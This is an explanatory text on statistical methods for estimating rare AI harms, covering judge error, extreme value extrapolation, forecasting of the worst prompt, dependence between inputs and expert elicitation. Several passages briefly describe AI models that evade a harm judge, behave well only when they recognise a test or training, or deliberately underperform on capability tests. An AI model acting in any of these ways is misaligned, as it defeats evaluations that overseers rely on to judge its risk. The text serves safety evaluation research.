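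The center's more specific goal is the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, for any trained network, a calculation using its weights and a suitable explanation of its structure can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Researchers call such a calculation mechanistic estimation.

To be useful for rare events, an estimation method has to do much better than match sampling, at least if accuracy is measured by squared error. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, plain sampling with a million samples has a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. A method that always estimates zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, even though it gives no information.

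In 2026, Wilson Wu, Hilton, Paul Christiano and three co-authors reported success with a method for wide networks with random weights. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method starts with normally distributed inputs and calculates how the distribution changes from layer to layer. It tracks cumulants, which are the mean, the variance and further quantities that measure skew and other departures from a normal distribution. The method can be more accurate than plain sampling for the same amount of computation, including for some events in which the output passes a threshold it rarely reaches.

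Random weights make the calculation much easier. In a wide layer, each value is a sum of many nearly unrelated terms, so its distribution is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well. Training creates the relationships between those terms that make the network useful. Parulekar and Liu note that the activations of trained language models have heavy tails and a few extreme dimensions. Quadratic logit decomposition, an early attempt at this kind of reasoning, already suffers from its independence assumption in models with one to four layers. A method for modern AI models would also have to handle realistic text and answers that are thousands of tokens long.

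### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

All the methods that sample harmful answers need a judge to label them, usually another AI model. If harmful answers are rare enough, most of the answers the judge flags will be harmless.

Suppose one answer in 100,000 from an AI model is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million answers would then include about 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 false alarms. The measured rate would be about 0.101%, which is 101 times the true rate, and only about 1% of the flagged answers would be harmful. More samples or a better sampling method would not remove this bias.

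If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate. The two errors have very different effects. Catching only half the harmful answers halves their contribution, which hardly matters when other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. A false-positive rate far above p hides the true rate completely.

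The analyst could in theory solve the equation for p, but estimating a true rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% would require knowing f to within one in a million. If f is 0.1%, measuring it that precisely would take about a billion harmless answers with reliable labels.

Having people check only the flagged answers takes much less work. Ten million answers would include about 100 harmful ones and 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would read about 10,100 answers to get a relative error of 10%. The check also works with importance sampling if the analyst adds up only the weights of confirmed cases. It is especially important there because a program that searches for answers the judge scores highly may learn to produce harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. But reviewers who read only flagged answers can't find the harmful ones the judge missed, and Angell and colleagues point out that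 a capable misaligned model might produce harm that evades detection.

False positives also distort the outer layer. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the answers to every prompt, every prompt appears to have an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 tries will almost always produce at least one flagged answer. The judge in Angell and colleagues' experiment must have had a lower false-positive rate, at least for Olmo-3-7B, because 82% of requests to that model had no flagged answer in 10,000 tries. If the rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 2 in 100,000. Even a rate that low could account for many of the flagged answers from the safest models.

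A judge's error rates also change with the material. Wang and colleagues correct for errors in their learned score using a factor they calculate from labelled examples. When they kept the same factor for a different style of attack, the estimate was off by about 42%. Recalculating the factor reduced the error to 2.9%, but required new labels.

### Unrealistic prompts and models that notice a test

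Even with a perfect judge, any overall rate would depend on the distribution of prompts, and nobody has a reliable distribution for the prompts that an AI model will receive next year. Wu and Hilton used random tokens, and Angell and colleagues used a fixed list of harmful requests. Eshra and colleagues invented a distribution, and they say that their results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

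The choice of prompts can affect an estimate more than the method of estimation does. When Eshra and colleagues switched the language model that supplies the vocabulary for their prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. For one Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an extremely long answer was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable. Eshra and colleagues tested Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B with the same two sets of prompts. With both sets, Qwen was more likely to give very long answers and Nemotron was more likely to repeat itself. The size of the difference was much less consistent than its direction. Nemotron was 1.2 times as likely as Qwen to repeat itself with one set and 7 times as likely with the other.

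In a risk model, the analyst can estimate a request's elicitation probability separately from how often users make that request. Suppose a kind of request has an elicitation probability of 28%, but makes up anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 real prompts. The overall rate is then between 0.28 and 28 in a million. Nearly all of that uncertainty is about how often users make the request, so further tests of the AI model would hardly reduce it. Records of real use, if the developer has them, would help more.

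An AI model might also behave differently because it recognises that a prompt is a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations but never when it notices a test, and it notices 99% of tests. The measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the error. Strings of random tokens or lists of obviously harmful requests may be especially easy to recognise as tests.

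Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, a model that looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest using a distribution of prompts so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to every prompt the model could receive in real use, and then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. The result would show whether dangerous prompts exist, but not how often they would lead to catastrophe in real use, because real prompts have a different distribution. The method would also have to measure extremely small probabilities, possibly for triggers that no search can find.

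## Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

Some events that a risk model needs are too rare to sample, and nobody can rerun history to collect more catastrophes. To estimate the probability or size of losses larger than any on record, an analyst has to fit a curve to the largest observations and extend it. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies which curves to use.

### The shapes a tail can take

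The largest of n independent draws from the same distribution tends to grow with n. If its distribution converges after shifting and rescaling, the limit belongs to one of three families. The limit is Gumbel for distributions with fairly light tails, such as the normal and the exponential, and also for the lognormal. It is Fréchet for power laws and Weibull for many distributions with an upper bound.

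Using only the single largest draw wastes data, so analysts usually fit all the observations above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount by which an observation Y exceeds u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), and if ξ is negative, no observation can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

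Solving for the level that an observation exceeds with a small probability p gives

level = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p_u/p)^ξ − 1)

where p_u is the share of observations above u. Engineers call this a return level when they express it in years. The 100-year flood level, for example, is the one that the year's highest flood has a 1% chance of exceeding.

Suppose an analyst has records of 1,000 incidents, 50 of which cost more than $10 million, and wants to estimate the cost that only one incident in 100,000 would exceed. If σ is $10 million, the estimate is $51 million when ξ is −0.2, $95 million when ξ is 0 and $1.4 billion when ξ is 0.5.

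Fifty large incidents are too few to choose between these values. The usual estimate of ξ from a large number k of excesses has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). If the estimate is 0.5 and k is 50, the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.08 to 0.92. Across that interval, the return level ranges from $135 million to $27 billion, even if the analyst knows σ exactly.

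### Choosing the threshold

The generalised Pareto distribution is a good approximation only far out in the tail. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary observations that distort the fit, while one that is too high leaves too few observations for a reliable estimate. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold. Many of them rely on the fact that if the distribution fits above one threshold, it also fits above every higher one with the same ξ. The analyst can therefore fit the distribution at a range of thresholds and look for the lowest one above which the estimate of ξ stays steady.

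The share of the data above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows, so a fixed share, such as the top 5%, isn't a good rule. Belzile and Davison suggest having at least about 20 observations above the threshold. Even a good fit can imply a maximum that doesn't exist. For normally distributed data, ξ should be zero in the limit, but convergence is so slow that the fitted ξ is negative, which would mean the distribution has an upper bound.

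The choice of threshold also adds uncertainty that most published intervals leave out. Murphy, Tawn and Varty point out in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) that analysts typically treat the threshold as known once they have chosen it, which makes their intervals unreliable. A remedy is to resample the data many times and choose a new threshold for each resample.

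Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, measured how unreliable the intervals can be with little data. They drew 200 values from a lognormal distribution, fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to those above 1.8 (about 24 of them), and calculated 95% intervals for the probability that a value falls in various ranges. Over repeated samples, the intervals contained the true probability only 62% of the time for the range from 4 to 5, and 37% for 9 to 10.

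### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer faces the same problem when an AI model tested on 1,000 prompts is about to receive 100,000. In the Anthropic study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest elicitation probabilities in the smaller set to forecast the highest in the larger set.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

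ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% a score of −1.5, and 50% a score of 0.37. Any forecast score converts back into a valid probability, whereas a line through the probabilities themselves could rise above 1.

They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. If S is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, this means that for high scores

ln S = aψ + b

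The program takes the ten highest scores, estimates S for each from its rank, and fits a and b by least squares. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a.

For example, suppose the line through the results of 1,000 prompts gives a score of −2.0 at one prompt in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The score rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, so it reaches −0.5 at one in 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 19%, compared with about 1% for the worst prompt in the test.

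The same line gives the share of prompts above a given elicitation probability, which is a nested expectation. In the example, the estimated share above 50% is about one prompt in 5.4 million. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of n prompts once.

The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify assuming one partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but mostly by testing the assumption.

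### How well the forecasts did

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts. They calculated the probability that each of several Claude models would answer with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. They divided the prompts into small evaluation sets and much larger deployment sets, and compared the line's forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores.

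| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Worst prompt: typical error | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold: typical error | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk: typical error | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

The baseline does badly because ordinary prompts, which make up nearly all the data, determine its forecast for extreme ones. The line's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

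The errors in the table are averages on a logarithmic scale. If 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was a factor of 50, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Misses on tiny probabilities would matter little to someone asking whether any single prompt reliably works, but more to someone estimating total harm across billions of prompts.

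In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a key term. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst prompt tested. But the deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues also forecast from estimates of actual harmful answers, though only from 30% of their prompts to the other 70%.

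No test in the Anthropic study extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers change their prompts after seeing how the AI model responds.

### Why the line can miss

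The main later test, in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), separates the forecast error into parts. One part comes from estimating rarity by rank. The program estimates the probability of exceeding the highest of 1,000 scores as one in 1,001, but the true probability, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The forecasts therefore tend to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight, which may help explain why only 34% of the Anthropic forecasts were too low.

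A second part of the forecast error comes from curvature in the tail beyond the data. The forecast is too low if the true tail bends upward there and too high if it flattens.

The most dangerous error arises when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which users try to extract a password from a language model, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a test without them describes only ordinary prompts. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead can correct for curvature, but no curve fitted only to ordinary prompts provides information about the missing attacks.

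Another test of the method used real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection. The score measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

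However, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five other scores, such as answer length. For one similar score based on offensive words, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Multiplying every forecast by a fixed safety factor therefore can't correct the method.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the AI model itself until its tail is straight. In the password game this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and a gentler version reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so a developer would also need other tests.

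Evidence from OpenAI suggests that ordinary use changes slowly enough for past prompts to be a fair guide to future ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from earlier ChatGPT models, had a new model write the next answer, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low: 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, when the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' prompts would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

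The study measured behaviours common enough to count, so it doesn't show that the tail is equally stable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if n is large enough, two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount at the one-in-n level, because two extra prompts in every n are enough to create the difference.

### When a few events supply most of the loss

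Extrapolation is even harder for losses, because the analyst usually wants the average, and when the tail is heavy the average may depend mainly on events larger than any on record. Suppose losses follow a power law with a minimum of 1, where the probability of a loss above x is x^(−α). For α above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1). If we rank events by loss, the top fraction u are those with losses above u^(−1/α). Integrating over these events gives their share of the mean, which is u^(1−1/α).

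| Tail index α | Mean loss | Share of the mean from the top 0.1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 | 72% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 3% |

Lowering α from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles the mean, and lowering it to 1.05 nearly doubles it again. Estimating α that precisely takes a lot of data. Hill's estimator, a standard method for power laws, has a relative error of about 1/√k with k large losses. If 100 large losses give an estimate of 1.1, the range within one standard error runs from 0.99, where the mean is infinite, to 1.21, where it is 5.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 1,900 large losses.

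Averaging the recorded losses avoids estimating α, but the result is usually too low. At α = 1.1, the true mean is 11, but about 91% of samples of 1,000 losses have a lower average, and half have an average below about 6. The average is still unbiased, because a few samples contain an enormous loss and have averages far above 11. More data narrows the gap slowly. With a million losses, the typical average is still only 8.4, and halving the gap takes about 2,000 times as many losses.

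Importance sampling solves this problem in a simulation, where the analyst knows the distribution, but it can't solve it for a historical record or for a distribution whose tail is too thin to begin with, as may be the case in SaferAI's risk models.

### Weitzman's infinite expectation

Uncertainty about α can make the expected loss infinite even when every possible value of α gives a finite mean. Suppose an analyst thinks α is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.2. The average of the mean losses over that range is a nested expectation, and it is infinite because the means grow too quickly as α approaches 1. Leaving out values below 1.01 gives an average of 17, and leaving out only those below 1.001 gives 28.

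The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind in 2009, about climate change. Economists call it the dismal theorem. In a simplified version, future consumption is e^Y times today's, where Y is normal with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation s. People value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. A common assumption is that halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, so that its value is e^(−2Y). The expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is then

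E[E[e^(−2Y) | s]] = E[e^(2s²)]

The inner average, e^(2s²), is 1.02 when s is 0.1, 7.4 when s is 1, and 66 million when s is 3. If people start with no firm view of s and learn about it only from a limited record, their remaining uncertainty about s has a power-law tail. The inner average grows faster than any such tail shrinks, so the outer average is infinite. More data makes large values of s less likely, but the outer average remains infinite for any finite record.

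A simulation wouldn't reveal that the average is infinite, because every run returns a finite number. An estimate that keeps jumping upward as the analyst adds outer draws is the warning sign. Capping s makes the average finite, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, because raising it from 3 to 4 multiplies the largest inner average by 1.2 million.

Weitzman accepted that the possible loss from climate change must have some limit, and he didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has to prevent climate change. He argued that the results of a cost-benefit analysis could depend heavily on that limit and on the assumed tail of the distribution, neither of which we can determine from the data.

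William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under the second assumption, society would pay almost any price to remove even a tiny chance of losing all consumption, but people don't behave that way towards other remote dangers, such as asteroids. He added that society can learn and change course before the worst happens, whereas the theorem treats the outcome as fixed.

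Also in 2011, Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. A strict climate policy could be worthwhile with either. He noted that climate policy competes for money with efforts to prevent other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and that society can't give up most of its income to prevent each one.

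In 2014, John Horowitz and Andreas Lange objected that Weitzman's infinite value applies only to the first guaranteed dollar. Once society has secured even 1% of today's consumption for the future, consumption can't fall below that level, so in the simplified version an extra dollar is worth at most 10,000 times its value today. The total amount worth paying is therefore finite.

These replies make the estimate finite, but not reliable. If changing the ceiling tenfold also changes the estimate tenfold, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of ceiling, and the analyst should report results for several ceilings.

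### Bounded losses and the shadow mean

Many losses have a natural maximum. A war can't kill more people than are alive, for example, so the mean number of deaths is finite even if a power law with α below 1 fits the record. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb developed a way to estimate such a mean in 2016. If losses y lie between a minimum L and a maximum H, they transform each one into

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

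This transformation barely changes losses far below the maximum, but stretches those near it towards infinity. If L is tiny, a loss of 1% of H stays at about 1%, a loss of 50% becomes 69%, and a loss of 99% becomes 460%. The analyst can then fit an unbounded power law to the transformed losses, z, convert the fitted distribution back and calculate its mean. Cirillo and Taleb call this mean the shadow mean, because the largest events that contribute to it may not have happened yet.

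They applied it to deaths in armed conflicts over the past 2,000 years, using the world's population as the maximum possible death toll. For the larger conflicts, the shadow mean was considerably higher than the average recorded death toll.

Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 0.9, the smallest loss is $100 million, and the largest possible loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The shadow mean is then $2.9 billion, but a record of 1,000 events would typically average only about $1.4 billion. Raising the maximum tenfold increases the shadow mean to $3.9 billion, so the method isn't very sensitive to the maximum in this case. It is more sensitive to α. With α = 1.1 and the original maximum, the shadow mean is $830 million.

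### Bounds without a fitted tail

An analyst who doesn't trust any fitted curve can calculate the worst case over all the tails that seem possible. Lam and Mottet assume only that the probability density is convex beyond some point a, meaning that it falls ever less steeply. Every common distribution has this property far enough out. The analyst uses the data near a to estimate the density's height, its slope and the total probability beyond a. An optimisation then finds the convex tail that makes the event of interest most likely. This worst tail consists of a few straight lines, so the calculation is manageable.

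In one sample of 200 lognormal values, none fell between 4 and 5, though the true probability of that range was 0.21%. The upper end of the generalised Pareto interval was too low, at 0.11%, and the worst-case bound was 0.88%. Over 100 samples, the bound was at or above the true probability 94% of the time for that range and 99% to 100% of the time for ranges further out. But it was much less informative in those further ranges, averaging about 660 times the true probability for the range from 9 to 10.

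The bound hardly constrains the probability of exceeding a very high threshold. A convex density can drop quickly after a and then continue at a tiny height for an enormous distance. If the density looks exponential at a, up to half of the probability beyond a could lie above any given threshold, however high. The method is therefore suited to thresholds just beyond the data.

Convexity also rules out a second hump in the tail, which a separate route to disaster might produce. If ordinary cyberattacks cost up to $1 billion and a rare kind always costs about $50 billion, the density rises again near $50 billion, so even the worst-case bound could be too low.

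In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) start from a fitted extreme value distribution and take the worst case over all distributions within a given distance of it. The result depends greatly on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose the fitted probability of a catastrophe is one in a million. Allowing a relative entropy of 0.01, which is small by most standards, raises the worst case to about 1 in 640. Allowing a Rényi divergence of order 2 of the same size, which penalises large changes in the tail more heavily, raises it to about 1 in 10,000.

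With that second measure, the worst-case probability far out in the tail falls roughly as the square root of the fitted probability, which halves the tail index. A fitted index of 1.8 gives a mean of 2.25 times the minimum loss. Halving the index to 0.9 makes the worst-case mean infinite unless the loss has a maximum. The data can't determine how large the allowance should be, because the distributions differ mainly where there are no observations. Calculating the bound for several allowances at least shows how small an error in the fitted tail would change a decision.

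## Errors in the inputs and in the assumption of independence

A simulation can have almost no sampling error or bias and still give a badly wrong probability. Errors in the inputs, or in how the risk model combines them, carry through to the output, and running the simulation longer does not reduce them.

### An interval three points wide

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is surprisingly narrow, since estimates in the expert surveys the preprint cites range from 5% to 80%.

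The risk model contains six threats, such as an AI model that deceives its developers. Each threat has a base probability and two or three barriers, each with a probability of failing. For deception, the central values are 20% for the base probability and 60%, 50% and 45% for the failure of its three barriers, which multiply to 2.7%. The combined probability for all six threats is about 12.4%.

Every input has a triangular distribution, which rises linearly from a minimum to a most likely value and then falls linearly to a maximum. For the barriers, the minimum and maximum are 10 percentage points below and above the central value. The program draws all the inputs independently 1,000 times and calculates the total each time.

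When independent inputs are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add. For deception, the base probability has a standard deviation of 14% of its mean, and the three barriers have standard deviations of 7%, 8% and 9% of theirs, which combine to about 20%. The other threats have similar figures. Much of this error cancels when the six independent threats are added, so the total has a standard deviation of only about 9% of its mean. That implies a 90% interval of roughly 11% to 15%, slightly wider than the published one. With 1,000 draws, the median has a standard error of only about 0.04 percentage points, so more draws would make little difference.

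The interval is narrow because the input ranges are narrow and the inputs vary independently. According to the preprint's notes, its authors inferred many of the ranges from sources that don't state them directly. A triangular distribution also gives zero probability to values outside its range. The model's range for the base probability of runaway self-improvement is 10% to 20%, so it gives no weight to an expert who believes the probability is 5% or 50%. If every base probability were three times too high, the interval would be just as narrow relative to the estimate.

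The assumption of independence has an even larger effect. Alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the six threats, but the risk model treats them as three unrelated barriers. If they work worse than expected against one threat, they will probably work worse against the others. If all the inputs moved together from their 5th percentiles to their 95th, the interval would be about 6% to 23%. The preprint's sensitivity analysis also suggests that the reported interval is too narrow. Setting just the six base probabilities to their minimums gives 8.2%, and to their maximums, 17.9%.

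### Six steps and a few skilled attackers

Multiplying the failure probabilities of barriers also assumes that the failure of one barrier does not make the next more likely to fail. This assumption can cause much larger errors when the probabilities are small.

Suppose an attack has six steps and each has a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds one time in a million. Now suppose that 1% of attackers are highly skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.6. To keep the average at 10%, the other 99% must succeed at each step with probability 0.0949. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all six steps is then

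0.01 × 0.6⁶ + 0.99 × 0.0949⁶ ≈ 0.000467

or 467 in a million. Skilled attackers account for more than 99% of it.

An analyst who looked for this dependence in data would probably miss it, because the correlation between any two steps is only 0.028, and an estimate of it from a record of 1,000 attackers has a standard error of about 0.03.

One solution is to ask experts for conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of passing each step given success at all the earlier ones. For the six steps, these are 10%, 12.5%, 24%, 46%, 57% and 60%, and their product is 467 in a million. The later figures are high because few unskilled attackers get that far.

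In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each step's probability given success at the previous one. This works if the experts assume that all the earlier steps succeeded too. If they considered only the previous step, they would put each of the last five steps at 12.5%, and the product would be about 3 in a million. The experts also have to realise that attackers who reach a late step are more skilled than average.

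### Common causes, copulas and bounds

Attacker skill is a common cause, because it affects every step. In a Bayesian network, the analyst can represent it as a node with arrows to all the steps, calculate the attack's probability at each skill level, and average the results. The only common cause in SaferAI's cyber models is the AI model's benchmark score. The published results fix that score at one value, so the score can't represent differences between attackers. But each scenario specifies a type of attacker, which removes some of those differences.

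Murray and colleagues warn in their method paper about another common cause. Tests may not reveal everything an AI model can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this has happened and that, if so, each of the six steps has a 30% chance of success. The average probability of a successful attack then rises from 1 in a million to about 74 in a million.

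An analyst who suspects dependence but can't identify its cause can use a copula to link the steps without changing their individual probabilities. A normal copula gives each step a standard normal variable and counts the step as a success when the variable exceeds 1.28, which happens 10% of the time. Correlating the six variables makes joint successes more common.

An analyst can also calculate bounds that assume nothing about dependence. The probability that several events all happen is at most the smallest of their individual probabilities. For n events, it is at least the sum of those probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

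| Assumption about the six steps | Successful attacks per million |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 |
| Normal copula, correlation of 0.028 between steps | 15 |
| 1% skilled attackers, correlation of 0.028 between steps | 467 |
| Normal copula, correlation of 0.5 between the normal variables | about 4,200 |
| No assumption | 0 to 100,000 |

The second and third rows have the same correlation between every pair of steps, but their results differ by a factor of 30. Correlations between pairs therefore don't determine the chance that all six steps succeed, and an analyst who uses a copula should try more than one kind.

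The bounds are often too wide to settle a decision, but they show how much a result depends on assuming independence. With the preprint's average inputs, the probability of losing control could be from 0 to 39%, depending on how often the barriers fail together. Dependence matters less when a single step is enough to cause the harm. If that were true of each of the six steps, the probability would be 47% assuming independence and between 10% and 60% without that assumption.

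The preprint assumes that all its barriers are independent. Murray and colleagues describe copulas but don't use them, to keep their method simple. They also leave out any link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although they expect easier attacks to draw more attackers.

Jackson and colleagues think the assumption of independence is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But they warn that modelling the correlations between inputs can add more uncertainty than it removes. Ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations, and modelling one or two common causes instead, such as skill and the quality of testing, requires far fewer estimates.

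### How far expert estimates move

The inputs often come from experts, whose answers can depend on how the analyst asks the question. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in 2022. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median was 2%.

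The institute then asked members of the public sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

This experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which of them mattered more. In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller for the tournament's participants. The guess is plausible, because many of the experts had thought about the question before. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 600.

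Wording does affect experts' answers in other settings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some AI researchers how likely a milestone was by a given year, and asked others for the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the two groups gave inconsistent answers.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving probabilities below 1% as a number of cases out of a fixed total, because percentages that small need decimals. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures, since people may take a larger X to mean a larger risk. An analyst could ask an expert for the number of cases per million, then show the answer as a percentage and ask whether it still seems right.

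People also tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that these biases can carry over to group averages. Part of the reason is that an estimate near zero has much more room to be too high than too low. If nine experts correctly answer 1 in 10,000 and the tenth answers 1%, their average is about 11 times the correct value. Errors also multiply across steps, so if each of six probabilities is twice its correct value, their product is 64 times what it should be.

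Precise answers can still be useful. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. But his example is the difference between 5% and 2%, which is little evidence about the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

### Which experts to believe

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A risk model that takes its inputs from only one group would leave out most of this uncertainty.

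Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, so the tournament also asked participants to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who predicted these answers best put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the 20% who predicted them worst. Among domain experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper's interpretation is that people who understand the opposing arguments see less risk. Another explanation is that people assume others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate will predict the group badly, whether or not the estimate is right.

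By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, and superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters also gave the lower estimate of AI risk, so their larger error about AI progress is a reason not to rely on their risk estimate alone. But these questions can't test forecasts of rare catastrophes. If 38 independent events each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 96% chance that none occurred, so observing none would barely help distinguish that probability from one in a million.

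SaferAI's nine human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues measured whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. This measures consistency with the group rather than accuracy, since an expert far from the consensus may be right.

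Language models make it much easier to collect estimates, but agreement among those estimates can be misleading. SaferAI's five simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did, and sometimes predicted that a more capable AI model would help attackers less. All five were the same language model, so they probably shared many errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates would be only as good as averaging those of 1.2 independent experts.

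To test a human reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. Review can therefore catch some bad inputs, though the test involved only one reviewer. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has shown that language models estimate these risks accurately in absolute terms. Human estimates aren't a firm standard either, because groups of experts disagree with one another.

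### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Suppose one expert puts a probability at 10% and another at one in a million. The ordinary average is 5%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, √(0.1 × 0.000001), or about 0.03%, 158 times lower. If the second expert had said one in a billion, the ordinary average would still be 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.001%.

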